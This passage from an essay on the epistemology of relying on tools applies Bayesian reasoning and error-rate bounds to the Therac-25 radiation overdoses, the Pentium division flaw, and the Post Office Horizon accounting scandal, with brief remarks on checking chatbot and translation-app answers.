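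A check can raise confidence in a tool only if the tool could have failed it. Suppose Roxanne is 70 per cent confident that her gauge works and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is broken. Her method is certain to give the result "right again" in either case. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after one reading should be 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1), which is still 0.7, and it should be the same after a thousand readings. Suppose she then fills her 40-litre tank when the gauge reads a quarter, and the pump stops at 30 litres. This is a real test, because the amount pumped could have differed from what the gauge implied. If a working gauge would match the pump nine times in ten and a broken one only one time in ten, her confidence should rise to about 95 per cent.

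Users of AI tools often reason as Roxanne does, without noticing. A person who has asked a chatbot 200 questions about history and believed all the answers may feel that it has been right 200 times, but she only knows it was right when she looked up the answer elsewhere and found that it matched. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure adds little, unless independent tests have shown that its answers are more accurate when it expresses more confidence. Translating a sentence into another language and back is slightly better, since a mismatch would reveal that something is wrong, but it is still not an independent check.

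Durán's theory avoids the bootstrapping problem only if his indicators are read as things someone must find outside the algorithm. The owner of a reliable app is otherwise justified, by the definition alone, in believing its first output and can start bootstrapping from it.

### What the traveller would have to do

A defender of transparency would want the app to show the traveller how it got from the label to the dose. If the app lays the translation over the photograph, she can see which printed numeral became "2", and digits are often the one part of a foreign label she can read. But she still cannot read the words around the digits, which determine whether she takes two tablets a day or two every hour.

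Durán would have her find out whether anyone had tested the app on medicine labels in this language, whether pharmacists were involved, and how they responded to the results. A high score for translating news articles would not be enough, a point Duede would especially stress. Symons and Horner would warn her that such testing cannot rule out a serious error on a label nobody tested.

Ross would first ask whether a process that people can follow would work as well as the app. At noon, when the nearest pharmacy is open, asking the pharmacist is such a process. When the pharmacy is closed, Ross would weigh the harm of a wrong dose against the harm of no dose, and would still want some certifying body to have examined the app before treating it as anything like an expert.

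Lange's conditions are the easiest for her to use on the spot. She should hold back from relying on the app if its makers validated it for menus and street signs, since a medicine label is outside that area, or if a second app of comparable quality gives a different dose. And if the translated dose is 15 tablets a day and the box holds only 20, the box size gives her evidence that the app may not have used, even though she can't read the label.

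Koskinen's argument concerns science, but applied to the traveller in the chemist's shop, it implies that she should ask someone who can be held accountable for the answer. The app's provider has probably disclaimed that responsibility in its terms of use. Ortmann would require only that people the traveller has reason to trust have published tests of the app on labels like hers.

Three weeks of using the app successfully have given her decent evidence that it translates menus correctly. When she ordered what the app called fish soup, fish soup arrived, and a wrong translation could have brought her a different dish. But she has no evidence that it translates doses correctly, unless a pharmacist has previously read the same label and told her what it said.

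## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

The hospitals that used the Therac-25 in the 1980s had trained operators, staff physicists with instruments for measuring radiation, and a manufacturer they could telephone. Yet between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, three of whom died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from regulators' files, letters and testimony in lawsuits.

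### Two beams and a turntable

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. The machine accelerates electrons into a beam that destroys tumours. In electron mode, which treats tumours near the surface, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, which reaches deeper, the beam hits a target that converts it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. Because the filter absorbs so much of the X-rays, this mode needs about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

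The parts for each mode sit on a turntable, which rotates the right ones into the beam's path. In a third position, called "field light", a mirror and a lamp show the operator where the beam will land, and the beam should be off. If the machine fires the X-ray current while the X-ray parts are out of the beam's path, the patient gets a dangerous dose. Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with interlocks, electrical or mechanical devices that stop the beam unless everything is in position. AECL replaced many of them with software, so the same computer moved the turntable and checked its position.

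A single treatment is typically about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, based partly on later tests that gave very different results on different machines.

| Date and place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of her arm and shoulder |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
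| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads in AECL's test | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

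### Eight seconds in Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler prepared a man for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. She left him in the shielded room and typed the prescription at the console outside. She entered the mode as "x" for X-ray out of habit, because most patients had X-rays. She noticed, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The other entries were right, so she pressed the return key several times to keep them. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready", and she pressed B to turn the beam on.

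Leveson and Turner explain what the software was doing meanwhile, using the description that AECL later gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

1. It read the "x", looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. It was meant to watch for edits during those eight seconds. But the code cleared a marker too early, so it watched only during the first of several short waits.
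3. The operator made her correction after that first wait and was back at the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up. The screen showed the new mode. Another part of the program, running at the same time, used the new entry to position the turntable for electrons.
4. Once the magnets were ready, the software took the prescription as complete, because the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen. It never went back to the beam settings.
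5. The machine therefore fired with X-ray settings and the turntable in the electron position. Nothing in the software compared the two.

Programmers call this a race condition, meaning the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Here it depended on the operator's typing speed. This operator had become quick through practice, and a beginner would probably have been too slow to trigger the error.

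### "Malfunction 54"

The machine shut down after a moment, and the console displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital had no document that explained it further. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. *Medical Devices*, a later account by Leveson, adds that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work.

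The dose display indicated an underdose, with only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested delivered. The beam was so concentrated that it saturated the chambers measuring it, which made them give a low reading.

The console also showed "treatment pause". The machine had two ways of stopping. After a "suspend" the operator had to reset everything, but after a "pause" she could resume by pressing P, for "proceed", up to five times. She pressed P, as she normally did, and the machine fired again. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to fetch help when the second beam hit him. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

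Stoppages were routine on these machines. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 messages about the dose rate on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her instructors had told her there were "so many safety mechanisms" that she understood an overdose to be virtually impossible. If a clinic got only ten such messages each working day, its operators would press P about 2,500 times a year without hurting anyone, so they would have no reason to expect the next message to be different. In Hamilton, where the display read "no dose", the operator pressed P four times, and the hospital technician called afterwards found nothing wrong.

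### What AECL told the hospitals

The patient in Marietta told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire in electron mode without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL sent American users a letter in August 1985 asking them to check the turntable by eye for the time being, without mentioning that anyone had been hurt. AECL could not reproduce the problem, but it suspected a fault in the switch that reported the turntable's position. It changed the design and told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It also told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

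Five months after the Hamilton accident, a woman in Yakima developed red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied that neither a machine malfunction nor an operator mistake could have caused the injury. AECL gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement in safety had persuaded the staff not to suspect the machine.

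AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine without producing a Malfunction 54. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL told him it knew of no overexposures. AECL suggested the man had suffered an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, Hager found the calibration satisfactory, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

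Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning and ran in.

Hager withdrew the machine at once. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and the two of them worked at the console until they could reproduce the Malfunction 54 message. It appeared only when the operator typed quickly, and Hager needed practice before he could produce it at will. He first measured a dose of 804 rads, but realised that his instrument was saturated. After adjusting it, he measured over 4,000. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager told its engineer to type faster. The company then measured 25,000 rads. Hager wrote out the keystrokes in *How to Produce a Malfunction 54*, which any operator could follow.

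AECL then sent users a letter telling them to take the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and made AECL send another.

### The second fault

Disabling a key with tape did not prevent the accident at Yakima on 17 January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's position, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position. The console showed "beam ready", and the operator pressed B to turn on the beam. The display registered no dose and the machine paused, so he pressed P to proceed.

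While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the software ran the same test hundreds of times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold nothing above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the command at one of those moments, and the beam came on at full strength with only the mirror in its path. AECL repaired the software by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding to it.

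Because this accident resembled the one at Hamilton, an FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused both. If so, the switch AECL had redesigned was not to blame for the Hamilton overdose. Leveson and Turner say nobody can now determine which errors caused the first three accidents.

### The same mistake on an older machine

AECL had reused some of the software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived, then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that the same software error blew the fuses when the prescription was edited in certain ways.

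Nobody is known to have been harmed, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off. These circuits didn't use the software's record of what the machine was doing, so a mistake in that record could not affect them. The software check on the Therac-25's turntable was not independent in this way, because another mistake in the same program could switch it off, as happened at Yakima. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that whether software is safe depends on the system around it.

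The Therac-20's interlocks hid the software error by making it harmless, so its years of safe operation were evidence only for the software and interlocks together. AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without those interlocks. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

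### Who could have known

The Tyler operator used the machine correctly. She typed "x" by mistake but fixed it with the key provided for corrections before she treated anyone. The Yakima operator in 1987 did make a real mistake by leaving a sheet of film under the patient, but this had nothing to do with the overdose. The film even proved useful, because it appeared to match a fresh one that the hospital's physicist exposed with the turntable at field light.

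Pressing P to resume treatment is harder to defend. Nobody should restart a radiation machine after a message that no one in the building understands, and Canada's radiation regulator wanted AECL to make restarting impossible after dose-rate errors. But AECL had made P the ordinary response to a pause, and the operator's display showed an underdose. If the operator had not pressed it, the first Tyler patient would have avoided the second dose, but the first alone may have been enough to kill him.

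The operator had almost nothing to check at the console. "Verified" meant that the typed values matched those set by hand in the treatment room; it did not check the beam itself. The dose display was wrong in exactly the cases where she needed it. In Hager's recipe, the dose rate flashes at 550 to 575 for one cycle, about double the rate entered, but an operator would have to know to look for it, and by then the beam has fired. The only independent evidence available to her was the patient himself, so the hospital should not have treated anyone while both the camera and the intercom were out of action.

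The hospital's physicist could check more, but the tests he would naturally run would miss this fault. Calibration shows whether the machine gives the right dose at a given setting, and the fault appeared only after the operator edited the treatment settings quickly. Tyler's record of more than 500 patients without a serious accident didn't rule out the fault either, because the operator had been getting faster all along. Some hospitals did protect themselves. Vancouver, for example, added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. But few physicists had the time to assess a whole machine's safety design, and AECL refused to show users its source code.

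It was reasonable for the hospital in Tyler to rely on the Therac-25 until March 1986. Putting it back into service on 7 April was an understandable mistake. AECL had suggested that an electric shock caused the patient's injury, but the engineering firm had just ruled that out. The burn now had no innocent explanation and the machine's message was still unexplained, so the firm's report should have made the hospital more suspicious of the machine. Instead, it reassured the staff. They might have reasoned better if AECL had told them about the incidents in Hamilton and Yakima.

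AECL has no such excuse, because the reports from every hospital came to it. By the autumn of 1985 it had a patient in Hamilton with a radiation injury, no confirmed cause and an odd question from Marietta. In November it had notice of the Marietta lawsuit and a letter from the Canadian regulator, which asked for a check on the turntable independent of the computer. AECL did not install one. Asked to abolish the P option for dose-rate errors, it cut the number of permitted presses from five to three. Continued reliance was unreasonable for AECL from then on, before either patient at Tyler was hurt. (A supplier's denials come up again, this time in court, with the British Post Office's accounts.)

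It is less clear whether hospitals should have kept using the machine after the Tyler accidents. They knew of one fault and had a way to avoid it, and withdrawing a cancer treatment also leads to deaths. In February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, the FDA had AECL recommend an end to routine use, with an exception for patients whose need outweighed the risk. That rule seems right, but it came late. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which nobody had yet installed, would have prevented the Yakima accident. Those changes included a circuit that could shut off the beam without the software.

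### "Software never fails"

Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* uses the Therac-25 as its first example of an accident in which the software did not fail. The post defines a failure as an event in which a working part stops working, as when a fan blade snaps. The Therac-25's software had always fired the wrong beam after a quick edit, so the post calls this an unwanted "emergent feature" of the design rather than a failure.

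This is close to denying that software can malfunction, and the idea is useful in practice. After the accident in Hamilton, AECL looked for a broken part and settled on a switch as the cause. An engineer who assumed that every part might be working as designed would have examined the design sooner.

The software did what it was written to do only in the sense that the computer executed the code. The programmer had included a routine to detect edits, so he or she evidently meant the machine to detect them. It is hard to tell whether the software departed from its specification, because an FDA reviewer found an apparent lack of documentation on the specifications. The machine failed even if the software did not, because it was supposed to give a man 180 rads and may have given him 25,000. One person wrote the program over several years and left AECL in 1986. When lawyers later asked about the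 programmer's training and experience, none of the AECL employees they questioned could tell them anything.

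## The Pentium processor that divided wrongly

Intel released the Pentium processor for personal computers in 1993, and almost every one it shipped before 1995 got certain divisions wrong. Unlike the Therac-25, which had at least stopped and displayed a message, however useless, the Pentium returned wrong numbers that looked just like right ones. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, considered this the most worrying feature of the flaw.

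### Division by table

Earlier Intel processors did long division in binary, one digit of the answer at a time. The Pentium's designers wanted two binary digits at a time, which amounts to long division in base 4, and used a method called SRT, after its three inventors. At each step the processor chooses the next digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Negative digits let it correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high. In decimal, someone dividing 58 by 2 might start with 3 tens, which uses up 60, and then write −1 in the units column, because 30 − 1 = 29.

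Since the choice of digit only has to be roughly right, the processor can look it up in a table of 2,048 cells, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. Five cells that should have held 2 held 0. When a division reached one of them, the processor subtracted nothing where it should have subtracted twice the divisor, and the later digits could not correct the error. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows why this happened so rarely. A division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor has six ones in a row at a particular place in its binary form.

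The engineer Tim Coe found the worst known case, which Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, gives in full:

| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | Answer | Answer × 3,145,727 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449… | 4,195,835 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068… | 4,195,579 |

The answer is wrong from the fifth significant digit, and multiplying it by the divisor gives a number 256 too small. Anyone with a spreadsheet could try this.

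Intel explained that an engineer's script for copying the finished table into the chip had left out a few entries. Halfhill (1995), in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug*, repeats this account and adds that nobody checked the copy. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, doubted it because the gaps lay where they would if somebody had wrongly lowered a boundary of the table. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, settled most of the matter by reading the chip's transistors under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, all along that boundary. Eleven do no harm because no division on the Pentium reaches them. A copying error would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so he concludes that the chip holds an accurate copy of a table that was mathematically wrong.

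The Pentium contains a circuit that tests the table by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if any cell changes. This test would have caught a damaged cell, but as Shirriff points out, it could only confirm that the table held the values Intel intended. Those values included the error, so every flawed chip could pass.

### How Nicely found the error

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. He spread the work over several computers and added a Pentium in March 1994. To check its results, his program recalculated some published figures and computed each reciprocal twice, once with the processor's division hardware and once with a slower routine for very long whole numbers.

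In June his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published one. He spent the summer searching about 3,000 lines of code, found that his compiler made mistakes under certain settings, and for a while thought this was the cause. Then, on 4 October, the Pentium's sum of reciprocals differed from an older 486 computer's by far more than rounding could explain. The second method on the Pentium had not exposed the error, because its sum differed from the first by less than ordinary rounding error. Its reciprocals were wrong too, apparently because the long-number routine made some use of the same hardware.

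Comparing two totals tested every division that went into them at once, but it did not show which machine was wrong or why. To find the error, Nicely narrowed the range until he found that the Pentium was getting 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong. He then tested the other possible causes.

| Suspect | Nicely's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Another programming language and a spreadsheet | Still wrong |
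| Motherboard | A colleague's Pentium with another maker's board | Still wrong |
| PCI bus, which links the processor to other parts | A 486 with the same kind of bus | Correct |
| Division hardware | The same Pentium with that unit switched off | Correct |

On 22 October he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office-supply shop, and it made the same error.

Nicely called Intel's technical support two days later. After six days without an explanation, he emailed about a dozen writers and magazines, and a contact of one recipient posted the message online. On 2 November an Intel manager told him that his analysis was essentially correct and that Intel had already noticed the flaw in its own testing. Nicely later learned that Intel had apparently found it in May or June, months before he traced the error to the chip. Intel had samples of a corrected chip by November but had not warned its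 customers, or even its own support desk.

At first Intel replaced chips mainly for people who said they did heavy calculation, and it held a $400 deposit until they returned the old chip. Gwennap reports that Intel tried to talk everybody else out of a replacement, though it would give one to anyone who insisted. On 12 December IBM, which also made a rival processor, stopped shipping Pentium computers. Eight days later Intel (1994) offered a new chip to any owner who was concerned. Intel's *1994 Annual Report* (1994) gives the cost as a charge of $475 million. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), that figure was a deliberately high estimate and also covered flawed chips that Intel had not yet sold.

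### Twenty-seven thousand years or twenty-four days

In the weeks before that offer, Intel said that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once every 27,000 years, and IBM said once every 24 days. Each figure is the number of divisions per error divided by the number of divisions the user does per day.

Intel assumed that the numbers in a division are random patterns of bits, in which case about one division in nine billion goes wrong. It also assumed that the user performs 1,000 divisions a day. That gives nine million days, or about 25,000 years. (Intel's published figure is slightly higher than these round numbers produce.)

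IBM Research (1994) changed both assumptions. It estimated that one divisor in 1,000 can cause an error and that, with such a divisor, one numerator in 100,000 does, so one division in 100 million goes wrong. It also assumed that the spreadsheet performs 4,687 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day, or 4.2 million divisions a day. At that rate, an error would occur about once every 24 days.

Combining each company's error rate with the other's workload shows where they part:

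| | 1,000 divisions a day | 4.2 million divisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| **One error in 9 billion** | About 25,000 years | About 6 years |
| **One error in 100 million** | About 270 years | 24 days |

Most of the gap between the companies' estimates comes from their assumptions about how many divisions people do, which differ by a factor of 4,200. Their assumptions about the kind of numbers people divide account for a further factor of 90.

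IBM was right that the numbers people calculate with are not random bits. When a computer subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, the result falls slightly short of 3 because neither decimal has an exact binary form. In binary, that result contains a long run of ones, which is what the flaw requires. Pratt calls such numbers "bruised integers". IBM's researchers combined ordinary prices and other short decimals at random, and found that between one result in 3,000 and one in 250 was a dangerous divisor. With random bits, they would have expected about one in 13 billion. In their example, a contractor calculates his yearly after-tax income from a 22.5-month job, and the Pentium gives $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67.

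IBM's workload is much harder to defend. Gwennap points out that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and the Pentium always gives the same answer to the same division. Repeats therefore add no new chance of error, and IBM's workload would require a user to enter or produce millions of different numbers a day. He adds that IBM ignored whole numbers, which are the most common and cannot trigger the flaw directly, and he treats one in 100 million as an extreme upper limit. Intel examined 510 spreadsheets from its own departments and said they confirmed its estimate. Halfhill notes that only an independent sample from many companies could settle the question, and that gathering one would take months.

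For an ordinary office worker, something between 270 years and Intel's figure seems about right. Other people used the same chip very differently. By Gwennap's reckoning, an engineering program might perform 100 million divisions a day and produce a wrong one about every three months, even at Intel's rate. Pratt had a computer start from the number 1 and combine its results at random, and it made 12 division errors in about 50 million divisions. He also took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by another. About one division in 400 then had an error of at least one part in a million. (On a flawed Pentium, 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999 comes to 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329.)

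Pratt's rate is over 20 million times Intel's, though both counted correctly. A tool's error rate depends on how people use it, so a maker who quotes one has to say what people were doing with the tool. If the translation app's makers measured one wrong dose in 500 on common painkillers, a traveller with a rare heart medicine can learn very little from that figure.

A risk that each user can ignore still adds up across many users, as it did with the travellers' labels. Microprocessor Report's *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem* uses Intel's own estimate to calculate that, among 270,000 heavy spreadsheet users, ten would encounter the error each year.

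### How much a clean record proves

Most people have no published error rate for a tool and judge it by how often it has worked. Suppose each result is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* results are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So if *n* trials show no error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

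For example, a tool that errs in 1 per cent of cases would get through 300 trials without an error only 4.9 per cent of the time. Three hundred clean results therefore support a rate below 1 per cent, and a rate below one in a million needs about three million. (This isn't quite the same as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is so low, which would also depend on how likely that was before the test.)

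To show that the Pentium gets fewer than one in nine billion random divisions wrong, a tester needs 27 billion trials without an error. Gwennap puts the chip's top speed at 220 billion divisions a day, so it could have run those trials in about three hours, if the tester had another source of right answers to compare against. Chatbot answers take longer to test because a person has to check them. At five minutes each, checking 300 answers takes 25 hours, and checking three million takes nearly 140 years of full-time work.

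The rule depends on three assumptions, and an AI service that its provider keeps updating can break all of them.

**The trials must be drawn from actual use.** A Pentium that passed 27 billion random divisions could still have failed on bruised integers (numbers just below an integer, such as 4.999999). A developer may likewise test a chatbot on exam questions while customers ask about their leases. A new feature can also bring in customers with new kinds of requests. The trials must also be independent. Recalculating one spreadsheet a thousand times counts as one trial, and asking the same question in 300 slightly different ways may not count for much more.

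**Somebody would notice an error.** If testers catch only half the errors, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Nicely observes that roughly a million people used Pentiums for over a year before the flaw became public, and none of them noticed it. He takes this as evidence that the flaw was harmless to most users, but admits that almost all of them may instead have been very careless. The makers of the mathematics program Mathematica had better evidence, because their tests had known answers. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (Notebook Archive, 2018) reports that their large battery of routine tests never ran into the error by chance. Someone who remembers no false answers from a chatbot may have missed them. An update that polished the chatbot's prose without improving its accuracy would lower the share of errors that users catch.

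**The tool has not changed.** This assumption held for the Pentium, whose division table was fixed in the silicon. But an AI provider can replace the model overnight and keep the product's name. If that happens after an office has checked 300 answers, the office has checked none from the new model. The old results still give some reason to think that the provider does good work, but the 1 per cent bound no longer applies, and the office may not know this.

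### A second machine

Nicely ran the same calculation on two machines and investigated when they disagreed, which let him find one bad reciprocal without first working out any of the three million correct answers by hand. After 1994 he encountered more than fifty other machine errors, mostly from faulty memory and disks. In several cases he suspected an error only because a second machine had produced a different result.

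The method works only if the second machine doesn't share the first one's flaw. A second Pentium would reveal an error caused by a faulty memory chip in the first, but it would give the same wrong answer to 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. The 486 would not, because it divided by another method and had no such table. (Two AI models can share errors in the same way.) Nicely therefore advises people to run any calculation that could affect someone's life or health on two systems with different processors, operating systems and programs.

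### Relying on the chip before and after the news

Before November 1994, ordinary users were reasonable to rely on the Pentium. They had no sign that anything was wrong, and they had good reason for the kind of confidence in processors that people now cite when they compare chatbots unfavourably with calculators. Checking every division on another computer would have taken far more effort than the risk justified. Nicely estimates that a wrong result from a Pentium was at least a thousand times more likely to come from software than from the chip, so a careful user would have done better to check the software. Even people designing reactors or bridges could reasonably use it, provided they confirmed critical results by a second method, which such work already required.

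Intel knew of the flaw from the middle of 1994. Its belief that the flaw was trivial for most customers did not justify hiding it from the few who did billions of divisions, because they could easily have protected themselves. Once the flaw was public, programmers devised a fix that checks for dangerous divisors and, when it finds one, multiplies both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This avoids the faulty entries in the chip's lookup table without changing the answer.

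Once the flaw was public, what Pentium owners should do depended on their work. Someone who wrote letters and kept household accounts could go on as before, since the error would probably never occur and, if it did, would usually affect the ninth or tenth digit. An engineer who ran large simulations could expect a wrong division within months and needed the fix or a new chip. Gwennap also tells mathematicians to treat everything they had already calculated on a Pentium as suspect. There were few reports of actual harm. Flynn (1994), in *Intel Facing a General Fear of Its Pentium Chip*, mentions a New York bank that blamed Pentiums for calculation errors, and physicists at Brookhaven who got wrong answers. Shirriff, writing later, thinks that Nicely was probably the only person to notice the flaw in real use.

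Shirriff and Nicely both consider the full replacement offer wasteful, and Nicely says that correcting the flaw wasn't worth more than $100 million. They are probably right about the average user. But under Intel's earlier policy, its staff judged over the telephone who needed accurate division. That depended on what each caller used the computer for, which the caller knew much better than Intel did.

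## The Post Office's Horizon accounts and the presumption that computers work

A Pentium owner who doubted an answer could divide the same numbers on another computer, but the people who ran Britain's post office branches had no second system to check Horizon against. The state-owned Post Office made them use this computer system from late 1999. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office expected them to replace it, and it took hundreds of them to court. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison, some lost everything they had, and some took their own lives.

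### The till and the ledger

Subpostmasters run most Post Office branches. They are self-employed, work under a contract with the Post Office, and often keep a shop on the same premises. Before Horizon, they did the branch's accounts on paper, sometimes with software they chose themselves. Horizon replaced both the till and the account book. The computer company ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, began developing Horizon to pay welfare benefits by card, and adapted it for the branches after that project collapsed in 1999.

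A group of 555 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office, and the judge, Peter Fraser, had to work out what Horizon did. In *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) describes a very large system that handled about six million transactions a day. Nearly all its calculations were simple addition and subtraction.

When a customer pays £8.40 in cash for a book of stamps, Horizon adds £8.40 to the cash the branch should have and subtracts one book from the branch's recorded stock. At the end of the accounting period, the subpostmaster counts the notes and coins. If Horizon's figure is £20,000 and the safe holds £19,000, the branch has a shortfall of £1,000. The count doesn't show the cause. A shop assistant may have stolen the money, somebody may have given too much change or entered a deposit incorrectly, or Horizon may have recorded a transaction that never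 took place.

Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping as a safeguard against errors. Each sale produces two entries that cancel out, such as £8.40 more in cash and £8.40 less in stamps. If one entry is lost, the books no longer sum to zero, and a clerk can find the mistake from the books alone. But if the system records a whole transaction twice, the books still balance because each copy sums to zero. The error then shows up only when the cash is counted and doesn't match the books, which is also what happens after a theft.

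### One delivery, four entries

This happened at Dalmellington in Ayrshire in October 2015. The subpostmaster there also ran an outreach service, a part-time counter away from the main branch, and took £8,000 in cash to it. The fault appears in the list that Fraser (2019), in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, attached to his judgment, and it worked like this:

1. The cash travels in a sealed pouch with a barcode. The user scans the barcode at the outreach counter.
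2. The user presses Enter to accept the delivery. Horizon adds £8,000 to the cash the counter should hold.
3. The screen should then clear. Because of an earlier automatic log-out, it stays where it was, as if the delivery were still waiting.
4. The user presses Enter again, and Horizon records the same pouch as a new delivery.

| Times the user pressed Enter | Cash in the pouch | Cash received, according to Horizon | Apparent shortfall |
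|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £8,000 | £16,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £8,000 | £24,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £8,000 | £32,000 | £24,000 |

The user pressed the right key, the pouch and the amount were right, and the screen didn't show that the first press had worked. Although the extra presses arguably caused this, the user was using a flawed tool correctly, or as close to correctly as a tired person at a counter is likely to get.

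Anyone with both sets of records could have spotted the error at once, because they showed one pouch leaving and the same pouch arriving four times. Fujitsu later found 112 duplicated pouches over about five years, and believed that 108 of them had been corrected at the time. The Post Office's corrections therefore worked for most of these errors, because there was a separate record of every pouch sent out. If a fault affected a transaction that only Horizon had recorded, there was no other record to compare it with.

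Other faults lasted for years. One is named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, which reported it in 2005. A Fujitsu support engineer wrote in February 2006 that it had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks. Fraser dates it to 2000, when Horizon was still being installed. The engineer's note was in Fujitsu's internal file of reported problems, where subpostmasters whose accounts didn't balance had no way to read it.

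### Why subpostmasters paid

The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses their assistants caused, but not for losses that existed only in a computer. In practice, the Post Office treated any shortfall as a debt. It had to know whether money was really missing before it could assign fault, and it relied on Horizon's figure to decide that.

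From 2005, subpostmasters could no longer put a disputed amount in a holding account at the branch. At the end of a trading period, Horizon let them either pay the money in or accept it as a debt to be settled centrally, with no option to dispute it. They could telephone a helpline, but they had to accept the accounts to open for business in the next period. Many paid out of their savings. Others declared that the cash was there when it wasn't, hoping that the discrepancy would correct itself, which gave the Post Office grounds to charge them with false accounting.

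A subpostmaster could print a list of the branch's transactions for the past few weeks. Fujitsu held the fuller audit data and the lists of known errors. Its staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts from their own offices, which the Post Office denied for years. Many subpostmasters who rang for help were told that nobody else was having this trouble, much as hospitals with a Therac-25 were told that there had been no similar injuries.

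Going to court did not solve this problem. In January 2007 the Post Office won a claim for about £25,000 against Lee Castleton, who had run a branch in Bridlington. He had repeatedly rung the helpline as the shortfalls grew. He had no lawyer at the trial, and the court held him to the accounts he had signed unless he could prove them wrong, which he could not do. He was also ordered to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

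### From section 69 to the presumption

Castleton's was a civil case. In criminal cases, English law had once put the burden on the party using the computer evidence instead. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a document produced by a computer could not be evidence of what it stated unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault was of a kind that did not affect the document's contents.

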